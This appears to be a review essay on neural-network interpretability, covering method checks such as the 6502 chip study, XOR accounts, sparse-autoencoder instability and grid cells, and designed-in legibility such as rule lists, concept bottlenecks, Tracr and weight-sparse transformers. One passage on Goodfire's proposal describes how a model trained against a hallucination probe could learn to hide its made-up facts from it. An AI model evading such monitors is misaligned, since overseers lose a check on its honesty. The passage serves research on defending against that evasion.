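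Freeborn claims only that understanding is usually fractured, so these exceptions don't refute the hypothesis. But "usually" is hard to test with a handful of networks that researchers chose because they were easy to study. The hypothesis would be more useful if it predicted when fracture occurs. The taxi and orbit experiments suggest that fracture depends on the training data and on how much past input a network can use, both of which researchers can vary.

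Whether people can understand a network is also a separate question from Freeborn's. The wandering taxi network sometimes outputs routes along streets that don't exist, but Beckmann and colleagues sorted 93.5% of its illegal turns into four kinds of internal error, and made such turns less frequent by correcting the network's internal representation of its position. The trained skull network makes no visible mistakes, but nobody has explained how its parts produce the picture.

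## Telling a principle in the network from one read into it

Two teams used different methods to study the same taxi network, and one found a broken map while the other found an accurate one. If results depend this much on the method, a reported principle may come from the method rather than the network. Researchers can check a method by trying it on a system whose principle is already known.

### A chip with a known design

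Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to carry it out on numbers held in small stores called registers. Engineers had already photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain, and treated starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours.

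"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checking which of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each mattered to only one or two games. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, but a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. That label would probably prove wrong as soon as someone tried a fourth game.

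Other methods had similar problems. The switching rate of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although the five examples Jonas and Kording give have no direct connection with brightness. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. The chip does use both signals, but knowing about them doesn't explain how it processes instructions.

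The choice of behaviour was part of the problem, because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. Both points favour the work on modular addition, where the network had one task and the researchers had an exact formula to test, over labelling a part by what fails when it is removed.

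### Many accounts of one small network

A method can also find too many principles. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possibility.

They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations that fitted all its activations. One reason is that a neuron's activation can have more than two values. If a neuron adds its two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as an "or" gate if anything above 0 counts as "on", or as an "and" gate if only 2 does.

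Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons in the network that could hold their intermediate results. They tested each match by copying the activations that supposedly held an intermediate result from one run into another, as in the swap tests on language models and Leela, and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. In total, 159 ways of matching intermediate results to neurons passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

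The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the problem. Many of the accounts overlap, and a circuit that works alone isn't necessarily the one the full network relies on. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an account has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of accounts fell, at least up to four functions. But choosing the simplest account didn't narrow them to one, and careful researchers can disagree in practice, as the two readings of the card-shuffling networks show.

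Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that several accounts can fit the same network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Anyone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several accounts of it. That is reasonable as long as the accounts also make the same predictions in situations nobody has tested, which is hard to know for a large network.

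### A translation that does the work

The swap test is stricter than comparing outputs, but a network can still pass it for an algorithm it doesn't use. An intermediate result may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train a translation that turns activations into the algorithm's variables. They swap one variable and translate back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that does a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some set of activations that would produce it.

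A small network for XOR shows how this can happen. Its first two neurons simply copy the inputs x and y, and its later layers output the size of the difference between them, |x − y|. Suppose someone claims that the first two neurons hold A = "x or y" and B = "x and y", and that the later layers compute "A but not B". That is a correct way to compute XOR, but this network doesn't do it, because its first layer has computed nothing yet. The claim still passes every swap with this translation:

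| A | B | Activations of the first two neurons | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (2, 2) | 0 |

For example, if the network runs on x = 0, y = 0 but is given the A from x = 1, y = 1, the algorithm has A = 1 and B = 0, so it should output 1. The table translates this into the activations (1, 0), and the network does output 1. The last row never occurs for a real input, but a swap can produce it. Its activations, (2, 2), work only because they happen to lead to the output 0. Whoever wrote the table chose activations that give the right answers, so the table contains the logic that the claim attributes to the first layer.

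The claim fails if each variable must have its own direction, so that changing A always moves the activations along the same straight line. Replacing A for the input 0, 0 with its value from 1, 1 moves the activations some distance along this line. Replacing A for the input 1, 1 with its value from 0, 0 moves them the same distance back. In both cases the two neurons' values start out equal and end up equally far apart, so the network gives the same output. But the algorithm requires 1 in the first case, where A = 1 and B = 0, and 0 in the second, where A = 0 and B = 1, so no choice of direction can satisfy both. The simpler account, that the neurons hold x and y and later layers check whether they differ, passes without any translation.

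Sutter and colleagues found the same contrast in language models, using the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, it matched models perfectly even before training, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. The match was nearly perfect with straight directions only in the fully trained model.

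Testing on new cases is another useful restriction. The flexible translation did badly when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences containing names it had not been trained on. (XOR has too few inputs for such a test.) Restricting translations to straight directions is riskier, because a network may store some concepts in other ways, and the test would then reject a true account. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a translation should be.

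The theorem doesn't undermine the swap experiments by Yang and colleagues or by Jenner and colleagues, who copied activations directly, without a trained translation that could have supplied the answer.

### Random weights and random starts

Networks with random weights are a useful control for other methods too, because they have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described each feature the autoencoders found, using examples, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the words that activate the feature. For the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally. The trained version scored higher only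 for smaller models.

The likely reason is that a random network still gives the word "dog" the same list of numbers every time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature that "the word dog" describes accurately. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores dropped almost to chance. They also found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. Training had produced more abstract features, but the scores didn't reflect this difference, so a good description score wasn't evidence of abstract features.

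Tigges and colleagues scored their neuron descriptions on how well they predict when a neuron fires, and that score needs a random control. The control matters less for their simulation test, because the guessed activations had to restore the model's predictions, and a random model makes no good predictions to restore.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead, holding some of its weights at or near random values and training the rest. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, though their reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type recovered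 43% of the features. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one autoencoder had a close match in the other. For a smaller model, the share was 42%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these had clear descriptions. The language model was the same each time, so the differences must come from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a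 full inventory of what the model uses.

Some of the instability may come from stopping training too early. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on little data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one setting, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstructions of the network's activations were already nearly as good with 5 million.

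*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers another explanation, that autoencoders with different starting weights can find the same plane but pick different directions within it. In a test with 100 artificial features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders reliably found the 80 but not the 20. Real features seem to follow this pattern in part. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), common features with clear meanings tend to recur, rare ones often don't, and broad groups of related features may be more stable than their members.

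### Grid cells

Sometimes researchers' choices put a pattern into a network before anyone examines it. The best-known dispute of this kind is about grid cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal grid. Many neuroscientists think they help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, for example in the dark.

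In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out its position in a virtual environment, mainly from its velocity. DeepMind reported that grid-like units "spontaneously emerged within the network". This suggested that evolution and gradient descent had produced the same solution because the task required it.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this in 2022. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) summarises their finding that networks trained on path integration almost always learn to do it but almost never develop grid patterns unless researchers insert these separately.

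One important choice was what the network had to output. In these models, it usually had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires at one place, rather than output its coordinates. Grid patterns appeared with only a few kinds of simulated cell. In one version, each cell was active at its own place and suppressed in a ring around it, and these response patterns had similar widths across cells. Such outputs favour internal patterns that repeat at a particular distance, which depends on the width the researchers chose. The researchers had therefore supplied much of the regularity they later found in the network.

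A serious reply from the other side is that a theory can explain when grid patterns should appear. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) used the mathematics of pattern formation to link trained networks to older models whose connections people had tuned by hand. Their *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* explained the hexagons partly by a rule that activations can't be negative, and reported that trained models fitted recordings from brain cells significantly better than hand-designed models did. They addressed the networks without grid patterns in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022).

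If the theory is right, the extra conditions are part of the explanation, not a trick. But the original claim would still be wrong, because path integration alone is not enough to produce the pattern. Biologists would have to determine whether real brains meet the extra conditions.

A grid pattern in a trained network also doesn't prove that the network needs it. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed units from a trained network and found that path integration depended on units with more band-like activity. The units with the most grid-like patterns were not crucial. Another model, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, does path integration without grid cells.

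Researchers have since made the proposed principle more precise. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review, argues that grid cells are the most efficient code for position that also allows path integration. If path integration were not required, cells that each fire at several random places would be more efficient. According to the review, the theory is nearly settled, partly because models with different technical details support the same conclusion. The review also cautions that a signal in a trained network might result from any of the many choices made in designing and training it, and that researchers can rarely test them all.

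### Networks that agree

If different people train different networks and all of them show the same structure, one researcher's choices are less likely to be the cause. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's image of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things.

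Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models by using pictures that had captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they listed the other captions that the language model represented most similarly, then counted how many items the two lists shared. The lists overlapped more for better language models. But the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 means identical lists, so lists of ten shared fewer than two items on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

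In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Different models still partly matched in which items they placed close together, which supports a weaker version of the hypothesis.

Other measures can understate how similar networks are. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, point out that two networks may have the same features but mix them differently in their neurons. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its best match in the other mixes that feature equally with two more, their correlation is only about 0.58. In pairs of small networks with 16 or 32 neurons, measured similarity rose sharply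 when the researchers compared sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. It also rose in the later layers of image networks, though it fell in a middle layer of one type of image network. This correction relies on autoencoders, which have their own problems with repeatability.

Even perfect agreement of this kind would not show that two networks use the same principle. These measures compare how networks represent things, and a principle also has to describe what they do with those representations. For example, two networks that learned modular addition can place the numbers around a circle in the same order. A comparison of the circles would score them as identical, even if one then uses the clock method and the other the pizza method.

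To show that networks share a procedure, researchers have to interfere with all of them in the same way and get matching results. Stander and colleagues did this with their card-shuffling networks. Similar representations in large models are a reasonable place to start looking for a shared procedure, but they can't replace this kind of experiment.

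## Designing understandability into trained networks

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if people decided in advance what some of a network's parts were for. They can write every weight themselves, or choose only the network's layout, data and objective and use gradient descent to find the rest. Several approaches lie between these extremes. Most of them make a system easier to follow but reduce its accuracy, require more computing power or narrow the range of tasks it can do.

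### Restricting the form of the model

Courts and hospitals sometimes use a model that nobody can understand and a second model to explain its decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that they should use a model people can understand instead. She points out that an explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary.

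Her main example is predicting whether a person will be arrested again. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that needs more than 130 pieces of information. A learning algorithm called CORELS found three rules that do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
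- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. A judge can apply them by hand, and there is less to mistype. If clerks have a 1% chance of getting each of a form's 130 answers wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest total of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

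where people choose λ. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for these data in under a minute.

In this example, the learned model is the one people can read. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it.

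### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her case is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data.

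In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned a separate curve for each input, and one of these linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home.

The modern version of this design is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It learns a curve for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, then adds them up, much as Stockfish's old evaluation added up its terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes. Methods that searched for very small models took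 much longer to train.

Comparisons with unreadable models give mixed results. Billa and colleagues describe *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks that found a small loss, and another on public policy that found no direct trade-off.

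Leaderboards are less favourable to EBMs. On *TabArena* (2025), which ranks methods for making predictions from tables, the best EBM had an Elo rating of 1292, while LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, had 1532. With that gap, the EBM should beat LightGBM in about one comparison in five. The strongest unreadable methods have since improved a good deal, and in a later version of the leaderboard, published in *TabAbax* (2026), a pretrained neural network was almost 550 points ahead of LightGBM.

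These ratings count wins, not their margins. *XNNTab* (2025) gives scores from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. XGBoost, another combination of many trees, beat both a single decision tree and a simple weighted sum on all seven. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from 0.015 to 0.19. A court might reasonably accept a score 0.015 lower in exchange for a model it can check, but a drop of 0.19 would be hard to justify.

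*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and her colleagues, extends the claim to images. Their group had built a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, so a person can see which parts it matched. It was right 80% of the time, while the best ordinary networks of 2018 reached 89%. It also relied on an ordinary network to compute how similar the parts were, so people could follow only the last stage of the decision.

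### Concepts chosen in advance

In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models, which have a middle stage that people can read. People choose a list of concepts and label the training examples with them. One network learns to detect the concepts in an image, and a second, usually simple, model makes the final prediction from the concepts alone.

For example, a model might grade arthritis in a knee X-ray from two concepts, a narrowed joint and bone spurs. Suppose training settles on

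grade = 2 × narrowing + 1 × spurs

and the first network gives one X-ray 0.9 for narrowing and 0.2 for spurs. The grade is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0. If a radiologist sees a spur that the network missed, she can change 0.2 to 1, and the grade rises to 2.8. An ordinary network has no such place to make a correction.

Koh and colleagues tested their models on knee X-rays and found that they predicted the grade about as well as an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best version, using 112 concepts, was right about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 82% for an ordinary network. The loss in accuracy is small, but somebody has to know which concepts matter and label thousands of examples with them.

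A more awkward problem is leakage, in which a labeled unit carries information that its label doesn't cover. Suppose older patients tend to have worse knees, and the X-ray shows roughly how old a patient is. Age isn't on the list of concepts, but the first network can give spurs a value of 0.90 in younger patients and 0.98 in older ones. Both values mean "yes", so the network still detects spurs well. If the second model is flexible enough, it can learn to add half a grade whenever the value is above 0.95, which makes the prediction depend on age.

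Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a radiologist confirms a spur in a younger patient by changing 0.90 to 1, she unknowingly adds half a grade, because 1 is above 0.95.

In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed how much extra information can leak through a network's concept outputs. They trained a network to detect two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. A second model then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs, on images without 4s or 5s. The correct value for both concepts was always "no", so the outputs should have been useless, yet the second model did well above chance.

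One remedy is to train the second model on people's labels, which are exactly 0 or 1, so that it never learns to use the decimals. This lowered accuracy on the birds to about 76%, so leakage may account for some of the better version's accuracy. McDermott's old complaint about misleading names also applies here.

### Networks compiled from programs

Tracr, released in 2023 by David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind, lets people design the whole procedure a transformer follows. They write a short program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer, and Tracr converts it into weights without any training.

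One such program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. For "x a c x" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one part of the first layer marks the letters, and an attention head averages the marks by giving equal weight to every letter so far.

Anyone who has the program behind a Tracr-compiled network knows what every part of the network is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that this legibility comes from the compiler rather than from a training objective. Compiled networks are useful for checking research methods, as Jonas and Kording's chip was, but a method that works on them may not work on trained networks, which may be much less tidy. Tracr also can't help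 with tasks for which nobody can write the program.

### Training with most weights at zero

People can also design a pressure towards simple wiring and leave the concepts and the procedure to training. In evolved networks, a penalty on connections had this kind of effect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter version to small language models trained on Python code.

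After each training step, their program keeps the weights farthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the matrix becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. Gradient descent still computes a change for every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if it moves farther from zero than one of the weights that were kept. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually reduces the number. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

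The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well. It switched off unneeded parts by fixing them at their average activation, and stopped at a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

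The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the text so far, as the Tracr program does with x, then checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The weakness of this design is that the average falls as the text gets longer. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, and the model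 should wrongly close only one.

Gao and colleagues found that it does make this mistake on long lists. They could also fool it by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests they use a similar method. A short description of a learned mechanism was enough to predict errors nobody had seen before, which is one thing a principle should do.

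However, the researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They could only partly describe the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. On harder tasks, concepts were still somewhat spread across several neurons.

### The price of sparse weights

Making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights led to both smaller circuits and better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, which Gao calls a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. This is partly because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so they can't skip much work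 when the zeros are scattered.

Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They hope to build a sparse model at the level of GPT-3, so that researchers can learn which circuits to look for in other models. Their models stayed readable only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this limit as an unsolved problem. In a comment on Gao's forum announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to things such as a model's high-level goals, which must involve far more than a few neurons.

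Sparse models may also help explain ordinary ones directly. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. They call these results preliminary.

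### Does the small circuit describe the model?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. Drori reports that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but that the search for circuits could produce misleading ones.

Drori made up a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model had learned to do this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten parts. Some neurons also represented different things in the circuit than in the full model.

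Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two people are always of opposite sexes, a circuit can get the right pronoun either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second. Sentences about two men or two women distinguish these rules. The full model was right on 81% of them, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Many of the circuits did, and they got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

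Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. He also set unneeded parts to zero, where Gao and colleagues had replaced them with averages, and this gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The criticism weakens the 16-fold figure, which depends on circuits found by the search. It weakens the account of bracket counting less, because the full model also made the mistakes that the account predicted.

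Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the search by studying single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The rule counted only if it accounted for most of the weight's effect on new text. By their strictest measure, they found such rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. In a pair of Drori's models with the same layout, they found them for 9.6% of weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one.

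The comparison within the pair is the cleanest evidence that sparse training makes weights more readable. But most nonzero weights still had no rule that passed, and the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Ordinary models are also easier to read when researchers look at whole neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe such models about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Changes to the architecture made Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 easier to read without a rule that kept weights at zero.

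### Choosing what training teaches

People can also intervene while a network learns. Goodfire's 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability tools to see what a model would learn from each training example, then keeping only the wanted part. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

In the essay's example, a model trained on many texts of arithmetic written in the style of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to divide the change that gradient descent would make into labelled parts, some related to arithmetic, some to pirates, and some to incidental habits such as starting sentences with "So". In principle, a person could ask for the arithmetic without the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because the model finds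 another way to represent the same thing. Goodfire says other methods do work, though so far mostly for fairly simple behaviours.

Goodfire proposes that people would judge what a model is learning while gradient descent would still find the mechanism, so nobody would write the network by hand. The resulting network is therefore not necessarily more readable than an ordinary one. The method also depends on correct labels, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features.

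The best-known objection to using an interpretability tool in training is that the model will learn to evade it. Suppose a probe detects made-up facts from a model's activations, and training rewards the model whenever the probe finds none. The model could stop making things up, or it could continue but represent the made-up facts in a way the probe misses. The second change may be easier, and the probe would then no longer work.

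Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail like this. In its own experiments, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change. The model in training writes an answer, the copy reads it, and the probe examines the copy's activations. The model in training can therefore improve its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire reports that this reduced made-up facts over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model.

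This answers the simplest form of the objection. A model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy happens to accept, and a more capable model might be better at it. The evidence also comes from one company and mainly from one kind of behaviour.

Another worry is that a tool used in training can't independently test the model afterwards. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, but admits this is untested. It also notes that the tools may share assumptions, in which case a model that escapes detection by one could escape detection by the others.

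### Starting from a known algorithm

Training can also begin with a network that people already understand. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, October 2026) applies this approach to recognising textures such as fabric or stone. Engineers had long built networks whose layers follow the steps of an algorithm, but ordinary training can change the weights so much that the algorithm no longer explains what a particular network does.

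They started with the scattering transform, a method from signal processing. It passes small ripple-shaped filters of different sizes and directions over an image, drops the signs of the results, and averages them over an area. It can repeat the filtering before averaging.

For example, in a row of pixels, fine stripes are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and broad stripes are 1, 1, 0, 0 repeated. A simple filter subtracts each pixel from the next. The absolute differences are always 1 for the fine stripes and alternate between 0 and 1 for the broad ones, so their averages are 1 and 0.5, wherever the stripes begin.

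Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights so that it carried out the transform exactly, added a simple classifier, and trained the whole network on labelled images. To keep it close to the algorithm, they penalised the distance between the current weights and the starting weights. They also proved that, if small changes to the weights have small effects on the output, a limit on the gap between errors on training images and on new images grows in proportion to

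R / √M

where R is how far the weights may move and M is the number of training images. Halving the distance lowers the limit about as much as using four times as many images.

When there were very few training images, the network with designed starting weights was more accurate on four image collections than both the fixed transform and the same network with random starting weights. With more images, it stayed competitive on three collections, but a different network built around the transform overtook it on the one least like pure textures.

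There is less evidence for legibility. The trained filters still looked like ripples, but the network had also learned to combine colour channels, and a small change in weights can still change the procedure a lot. In the Picbreeder skull, changing a single weight could produce a wink. The approach also needs an algorithm that is already roughly right, and nobody has one for ordinary language.

### What people design and what training finds

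| Approach | What people design | What training finds | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled network (Tracr) | The whole procedure | Nothing | Someone must be able to write the program |
| Network started from an algorithm | The starting weights and a penalty for moving away from them | Adjustments and the final classifier | Needs a roughly correct algorithm |
| Rule list or EBM | The form of the model | The rules or curves | Accuracy on some tables; poorly suited to raw images and text |
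| Concept bottleneck | The concepts in the middle | How to detect and combine them | Labelling, some accuracy, and leakage |
| Weight-sparse transformer | A limit on the number of nonzero weights | The features and circuits | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Intentional design | Which lessons to keep from the data | The mechanism | Depends on correct labels; the model may evade the tools |
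| Ordinary training | The architecture, data and objective | The procedure | People have to work out the procedure afterwards |
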